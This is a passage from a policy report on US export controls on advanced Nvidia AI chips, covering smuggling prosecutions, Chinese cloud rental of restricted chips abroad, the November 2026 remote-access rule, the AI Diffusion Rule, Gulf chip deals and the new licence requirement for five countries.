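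Sun's guilty plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and had not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The export-control conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, maintains that the defendants deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That statement covers only current leaders, and Liaw was both a senior executive and a director when the indictment came out.

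### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and *The New York Times* have reported that it is the largest importer of such hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks using public records, found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Ownership matters legally because, from November 2023, a buyer with a Chinese parent needed a licence for H100s even in Singapore.

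The other issue is whether Megaspeed still has the chips. Investigators can compare the number it imported with the number in its data centres. Its $4.6 billion of imports would amount to roughly 115,000 to 153,000 chips, assuming that each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $40,000. The chips in the data centres have to be physically counted, and the Super Micro case shows that someone must also check that the servers are real. Investigators would have to rule out a lawful resale or a move to another site before treating a shortfall as proof of smuggling.

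The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police. EconoTimes gives no figure for the chips found there. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 senior House Democrats asked the Commerce Department whether anyone had halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators. The two departments' public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

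On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment, which adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant. Shao runs an unnamed Chinese electronics company and works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (Chastain, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Chastain adds that a Megaspeed executive had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which helps to explain the political interest in the case.

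The new indictment is the strongest public sign so far that prosecutors think chips bought for Megaspeed went to China. They have yet to prove it in court, and the three defendants are all individuals. The connection between the cases does not prove that Megaspeed is the "Company-1" of the original indictment, since a broker can work for more than one buyer.

### A fake estate agent and an order that failed

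In Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used Janford Realtor, a Tampa property company that had never completed a property deal, as a front to buy Nvidia chips. Gerut reports that prosecutors told the court the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. The front was not sophisticated, and a seller who asked why a property company needed hundreds of AI chips would have had good reason to stop the sale.

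Sellers sometimes stop a diversion. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English, working with Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The three allegedly planned to use false end-user certificates and sham buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly sent Zheng a draft pitch for new partners that discussed Chinese buyers, and Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Police arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later.

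Cases like this one are probably under-represented in the public record, because a seller that turns away a suspicious customer has little reason to publicise it. The customer can then try another seller.

Prosecutors in California have brought at least two more cases. In August 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom it accuses of exporting chips and other technology to China through their company, ALX Solutions, from October 2022 to July 2025. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the indictment and arrest of another company owner on 1 October 2026. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the servers in that case went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In one Los Angeles case the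 documents looked valid when the goods left the United States because shipments to the declared destinations needed no licence at the time, so a port officer would have had to doubt the destination itself to find anything wrong.

Charges do not always lead to convictions. EconoTimes examined five federal prosecutions with a total of 14 defendants, including the Super Micro, Houston and Tampa cases. It found guilty pleas and court judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence, in a case it did not identify. Such a ruling can cause a prosecution to fail even if the smuggling happened.

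Washington's change of policy has also complicated a trial. A Houston judge, Kenneth Hoyt, had ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal White House material on President Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced Nvidia chips. In June 2026 Hoyt delayed the trial and withdrew the demand, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. A defendant would want the records because the government calls these exports a danger to national security in court while licensing some of the same chips for sale. But exporting an H200 to China without a licence is still illegal, even if BIS might now grant one.

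### What Chinese procurement records show

Prosecutors mostly start with the seller, whereas C4ADS looked for restricted chips in trade data and at their destination. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

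C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). Many of these buyers have ties to the government or the defence industry. The chips were often hard to spot because they were a small part of large orders covering many products and suppliers, and the sellers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised.

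C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four A100s through a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group. Minzu University of China bought a facial-recognition server for "smart" classrooms, which worries C4ADS because the Chinese government has used the technology to monitor ethnic minorities. Shanghai Maritime University asked for bids to supply two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for remote control at a container terminal but had not yet awarded the contract. Another case in the paper, at Peking University's Health Science Centre, involved a restricted Nvidia network switch.

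A contract shows who bought a chip, but not when or how it entered China. A100s and A800s were once legal to import, so some of these chips may have been old stock. An H100 or H200 in a Chinese contract would be much stronger evidence of smuggling, unless the H200 was imported under one of the new licences.

C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the amount of diversion. Its methods mainly catch sellers and buyers who describe the chips accurately in their documents, so a customs entry for "adapters" would not have appeared in its results. The court cases also support the view that its findings are too low. The 50 shipments it found, spread over three years, were worth less than 3 per cent of the $510 million that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in a few weeks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had taken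 chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

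## Renting restricted chips in data centres abroad

Chinese developers can use restricted chips without smuggling them into China. An engineer in Shanghai can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on its chips and download the result. Until November 2026, export controls generally didn't cover this kind of remote access. Estimates suggest that it has given Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggling has, and possibly a good deal more.

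### Why renting was lawful

The EAR apply when a controlled item crosses a border or passes to a new user or use abroad. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia imports nothing, and the chip stays with its owner. In January 2009, long before it controlled AI chips, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

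The arrangement needed a non-Chinese owner, because the 2023 rule also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore couldn't buy H100s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance. According to TechSpot, a Singapore data-centre executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and to stay within the rules.

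Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that BIS has even less power there, because selling a chip to an American company for domestic use is not an export. Tan thinks some Chinese firms probably do rent in the United States, but that most prefer third countries, where the US government is less able to collect intelligence on them.

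### Who rents, and how much

Some of the known deals are small. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. According to Asia Times, the arrangement did not appear to break any law.

Other renters have reserved far more. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan cites both cases and reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

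ByteDance is the largest renter on record. It plans to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023 with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani has priority access to Nvidia's newest chips and that Nvidia had no objection to the deal. An earlier cluster of older Hopper chips was probably a trial of whether the arrangement worked and whether American regulators would oppose it. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) treats the case as proof that the rules restricted where chips went but not necessarily who used them.

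ByteDance also rents from Oracle, the American cloud company. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits that relationship with making Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the world's second-largest AI hub.

Nobody has a reliable total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, measured here by 8-bit speed. The analysis assigned a range of possible sizes to each reported cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew repeatedly from those ranges. The ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty.

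King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the capacity set aside for American AI laboratories, which left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million available to rent, which is the upper bound. The lower bound, based on press reports and company statements, is 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

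The two central figures are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on which deals journalists happened to uncover. At either figure, renting would have added substantially to China's computing power. King calculates that the increase could have been more than 60 per cent. ChinaTalk, which estimates that China has more chips of its own, puts it at about 56 per cent.

Satellite images can help check whether the region has the capacity for so much rented computing. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one Johor data centre holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, although it lists the chips' owner as unknown. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) puts an Oracle site in Indonesia at 84,000. Neither figure shows how much Chinese customers use, but the region does have the capacity for a total in the range of both estimates.

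Chinese firms can apparently use the rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubted it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so an extra fraction of a second's delay in reporting progress to engineers in China makes little difference. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia. Distance matters more when a company has to spread one training run over several sites.

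### The May 2026 guidance and the bill in Congress

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved into it the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies buying chips. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS had to clarify this before it restricted renting.

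BIS answered a year later, in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the guidance left the 2023 requirement in full force. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators acting consistently with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their existing chips "until further notice". The guidance dealt with who could receive a chip, so a Malaysian owner with Chinese customers could keep serving them.

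By August BIS's enforcement staff were studying those customers. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes a review that listed countries with black markets in restricted chips and, separately, countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for enforcement staff to compile because this remote use was legal.

Congress had tried to give BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, including from data centres in the United States. The Act would not itself ban any rental. BIS would still have to write the rules, and cloud providers that broke them could face civil and criminal penalties. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in the controls. The House passed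 a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised bill, which still needed the Senate's approval. BIS acted in November under existing law.

### How section 744.24 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", a change that a footnote attributes to an executive order. The new term does not limit the controls to superhuman systems.

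The rule includes licences for five countries and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, but section 744.24 is the part that deals with renting. It regulates the chips rather than the rental service. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer restricted chips or servers if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China. The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so renting through a middleman does not by itself avoid it.

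Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also calls for data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. A server builder therefore takes a legal risk if it sends thousands of B200s to a new Malaysian company without asking who will use them.

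"Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

That is about 95 eight-chip H100 servers, or 42 eight-chip B200 servers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which implies almost the same number of H100 servers.

The threshold is low enough to cover every rental described above. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were about seven times the limit if they were B200s. Tencent's 15,000 chips are 45 times the limit, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 would be 108 times if they are also B200s. Even the engineers with the hard drives would have used about three times the limit if each of their servers held eight H100s.

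A customer just under the limit can still train a capable model. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would finish it in about five months. V3 was near the frontier in December 2024, though Chinese developers have since moved on to larger models and newer chips.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't put 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings and count them separately. It is less clear how to count several small Chinese customers in one building. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity",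 while Morrison Foerster describes a total supplied to "companies".

A licence can also become necessary after the chips have arrived. If a data centre starts with Korean customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese one, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence first. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even if nobody moves the chip. Morrison Foerster note that the requirement applies whether or not the person holding the chip took part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it sets no minimum share of American content.

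Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Under the rule, those that do not comply may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide all these applications case by case, with no default towards approval or denial, so it could shut down or permit most of the trade without changing the rule.

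The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products a shopper sees or which video comes next. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each site has a TPP of about 11.1 million, below the limit, but the total is more than nine times the limit. If the sites are not linked, none of the operators appears to need a licence.

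This works better for answering users' questions than for training one large model. When answering questions, each site can run its own copies of a model without contacting the others, and 700 H100s have enough memory for dozens of copies of V3. Training is harder because the sites must keep exchanging updates. That may make them count as linked, but the customer could set up the connection in its own software without any operator noticing. Tan warned in May that developers could distribute training this way to hide its total size. To catch this, someone would have to compare customer lists across competing companies, and a per-site threshold gives no operator a reason to do that.

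In the second case, a Singapore company with a local director rents 5,000 B200s, and its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. On paper the rental needs a licence, because ownership is part of the test, but in practice much depends on what the operator knew. If it asked for ownership records and received convincing forgeries, it may not have had the knowledge that triggers the requirement. If it ignored payments from China and daily logins from Beijing, BIS could argue that it chose not to know. But a customer can hide those signs too, by paying through shell companies and masking the location of its logins.

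A company with large Chinese investors may fall outside the licence requirement without any deception, provided its real headquarters and any parent company are outside the listed countries. The rule's customer checks cover ownership and control, so an operator might discover such investors and still not need a licence.

The third case is a data centre that rents 10,000 B200s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations, which is exempt. A few months later, the retailer starts training a language model on them. This new use requires a licence, but the operator may not find out about it, since the same chips can do both jobs and the invoice need not change. Heavy use alone wouldn't reveal the change, because a recommender also trains on large amounts of data. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes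 that they have the technical means to do so. Unless the operator checks the jobs, the exemption depends on the customer's description of its work.

### Objections from lawyers and industry

Nvidia warned its customers that they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Much of the concern among lawyers is about past deals. The law firm Morrison Foerster argues that BIS has made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. If BIS maintains that some of those arrangements always needed a licence, their operators could face penalties for deals they made when its published opinion was that cloud computing fell outside the EAR. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a fair defence of the policy, since it makes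 little sense to stop a company from buying a chip and then let it rent the same one, but it is a weaker answer to operators who relied on the old opinion.

BIS issued an interim final rule, so companies can comment only after it takes effect. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping the usual notice. Comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing operators must have their licences. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies use their comments to question the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

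Tan sets out several broader arguments that opponents of cloud controls made before the rule appeared. One is that customer checks cost money, so foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips, which come without such checks. That threat is limited for now because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. Other opponents point out that individual rentals are small, and Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were far too few to train a new frontier model. That may be true of the largest American models, but DeepSeek trained V3 on fewer and weaker chips.

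A better objection is that Washington loses a source of intelligence when it cuts Chinese customers off. American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese laboratory that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. The agencies lose that source if the laboratory moves to Huawei chips at home. How much they learn this way is not public. The argument is also stronger for allowing rentals from American providers than from companies such as Aolani, which the United States has less power to compel.

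China could also retaliate. After the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. BIS released the remote-access rule on the day President Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Critics who wanted tighter controls mainly complain about the delay. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025 but took no action until November 2026. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. BIS can't recall those chips, and an operator that already has all the hardware it needs may not worry much about "future export restrictions".

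## Deciding which countries may buy

Most smuggled chips and rented chips are first sold lawfully to a company outside China. BIS can examine that sale only if it requires a licence for the country concerned. Requiring licences everywhere burdens allies and many buyers who divert nothing, but if BIS requires them only where it has already found diversion, smugglers can set up somewhere else. The United States has tried both approaches. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing system, and in November 2026 the Trump administration replaced it with a licence requirement for five countries, in addition to those that already needed licences.

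### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, responded to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS saw some risk of diversion even when an approved buyer was in an allied country with good export controls. It therefore required a licence to send data-centre AI chips anywhere, and added a similar control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It made exceptions according to where the buyer was based.

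Lawyers describe the result as three tiers (Miller Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The third tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, where the presumption of denial stayed in place.

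Every other country was in the second tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states and the other 17 members of the EU. BIS would presume approval for these buyers until their country reached a cap for 2025 to 2027, and then refuse. It set the cap in total processing performance (TPP). At 15,832 for each H100, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The other limits convert the same way. A B200 is rated at about 36,000, so the limits would have allowed fewer than half as many of these newer chips.

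| Who could buy | Limit (millions of TPP) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
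| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The small-buyer exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The seller had to ship directly rather than through a distributor, and send BIS a certificate from the buyer confirming that it was within its yearly limit.

Approved operators, which BIS calls validated end users, were companies that had accepted detailed security requirements and passed a review by several government departments. Their chips did not count towards the country cap, and one country could have several approved operators. A company based in a first-tier country could instead apply for a single worldwide approval. It then had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing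 power in the United States.

BIS set the operator limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. As well as preventing diversion, the caps therefore kept the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries. They would have limited even an Indian or Polish company with perfect security. They would also have mattered in Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate for a single data centre in Johor, 584,000 H100-equivalents, is more than twice what one approved national operator could have held in the whole country by the end of 2026.

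### Objections, and a rule that nobody enforced

As soon as the rule came out, Nvidia argued that much of the technology was already widely available and that the restrictions would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. Oracle warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission complained that Washington had split the EU's single market, and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

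The Commission had a point, because goods move freely within the EU and the rule contained no claim that Portugal or Poland had diverted anything. A country qualified for the first tier if its government had measures against diversion and its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The second condition is a judgement about alliances, so even a country that policed its exports well could not be sure of promotion.

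Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from American partners and allies and from industry. BIS promised a replacement but left its contents largely unspecified.

The rule formally remained in effect for another eighteen months. Sellers still needed a licence to send an H100 to Brazil or Poland, but in practice they relied on an announcement that BIS would take no action. More seriously, the older requirements that the rule had absorbed were in doubt. According to Quartz (2026), it was unclear until BIS issued guidance in May 2026 whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia had been able to buy advanced processors. The 2023 requirements for several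 other groups of countries stayed in doubt until the November 2026 rule restored them.

### Deals with Gulf governments

While the Diffusion Rule lapsed, the administration negotiated with individual governments. Gulf buyers had needed licences since the 2023 rule, which gave Washington leverage. President Trump toured the Gulf the week BIS gave up on the Diffusion Rule, and he and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring their national-security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres.

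Press reports at the time described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest for American companies building in the United Arab Emirates. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, G42 had already agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to Gulf companies themselves. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify in its announcement.

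If each of these chips counts as a B200, one company's share comes to:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

That is more than one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for an entire country, but below the 1.58 billion the rule would have allowed one approved operator by the end of 2025. The first approvals therefore look much like the scheme the administration had just abandoned. The larger agreement would go well beyond that scheme, since G42's fifth alone would be 100,000 chips a year.

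The Diffusion Rule and negotiated deals differ mainly in how a buyer qualifies. Under the Diffusion Rule, the security requirements were public, and any company outside the third tier could apply. A negotiated deal can be tailored to the buyer and lets Washington demand concessions from a government as well as a company. However, outsiders cannot check whether its terms are strict. These deals also cover only the largest and most visible purchases, while a smuggler would be more likely to order through a small, little-known company.

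### The five-country licence requirement

The November 2026 rule deals with those smaller buyers in five countries. Besides restricting remote access, it requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Reuters described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, with pressure growing on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

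Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence, provided the exporter reports the sale. Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption spares BIS many applications from large companies that it can already reach under American law. It also gives smugglers a reason to set up American front companies. The Tampa property company in the Florida case was American, and a company like it might qualify on paper to receive chips in Kuala Lumpur. BIS would at least have a record of the shipment from the exporter's report.

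Prosecutors describe the buyer in the Super Micro case only as a Southeast Asian company. If it was in one of the four listed countries in that region, the new rule would have made the seller apply for a licence before each export, and BIS could have asked where a company of that size was putting $2.5 billion of servers. But BIS would have received the same forged leases as Super Micro's compliance team. A licence requirement is only as effective as the checks on applications, and BIS also licensed New Matrix, the company with the vacant office in Beijing.

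Under the rule, the Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It might restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, or lower their standing in the export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The summary of the rule does not define toleration. A government without the staff to inspect data centres could struggle to show that it isn't tolerating evasion.

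### How the five governments responded

None of the Southeast Asian governments refused to cooperate. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Vice commerce minister Kirida Bhaopichitr said Thailand did not want to be a stop on the way to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry.

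Malaysia has more at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. But the government also wanted Washington to clarify the rule, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported.

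On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept one that stopped Chinese companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Neither condition matches the licence requirement, which covers advanced chips entering Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks, since he referred to existing agreements. Five days later he called the matter "quite worrying" but under control, and two ministers were to assess the effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

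Brazil was the surprise, as the only Latin American country on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil, and suggests that the most likely one is a large data centre TikTok plans at the port of Pecém. If so, the requirement is a roundabout response, because sales to TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, already needed a licence anywhere in the world. The new requirement mostly affects other Brazilian buyers. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) points to the federal government's planned supercomputer and to private data centres that the government is encouraging through a programme called Redata. President Lula's government was still assessing the impact the day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos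 EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

### What those governments enforce themselves

Several governments in the region were already acting against diversion. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million worth of servers, which its law minister said might contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors used Singapore's own fraud law. This approach works when a buyer has deceived a seller, but it is much less useful when the seller knows the truth, as prosecutors allege of the Super Micro managers.

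Taiwan's prosecutors targeted the supply chain in their August 2026 indictment over the B300 servers. Local investigators can question and search Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese staff far more easily than American investigators can.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has had its own permit system, which requires anyone exporting American AI chips to notify the government at least 30 days ahead. A smuggler who mislabels servers won't apply for a permit, but the system makes the shipment an offence in Malaysia as well as in the United States. In November 2026, the trade ministry began checking with customs whether chips that entered the country had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, reported that enforcement agencies would help with the checks.

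Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation, as part of an inquiry that the FBI requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without the chips, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesia carried out the raid before it was on the list, so the listing is not simply a punishment for refusing to help.

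### Moving to an unlisted country

Under the November 2026 rule, a smuggler who can no longer use Malaysia can move to one of many countries where buyers need no licence. The move takes a new front company, a freight agent and perhaps a lease. C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips to China through Malaysia, Vietnam and India. Malaysia is now on the list, and Vietnam is in one of the groups whose 2023 licence requirement BIS has restored. Ordinary companies in India, Taiwan, Japan and Poland still need no licence.

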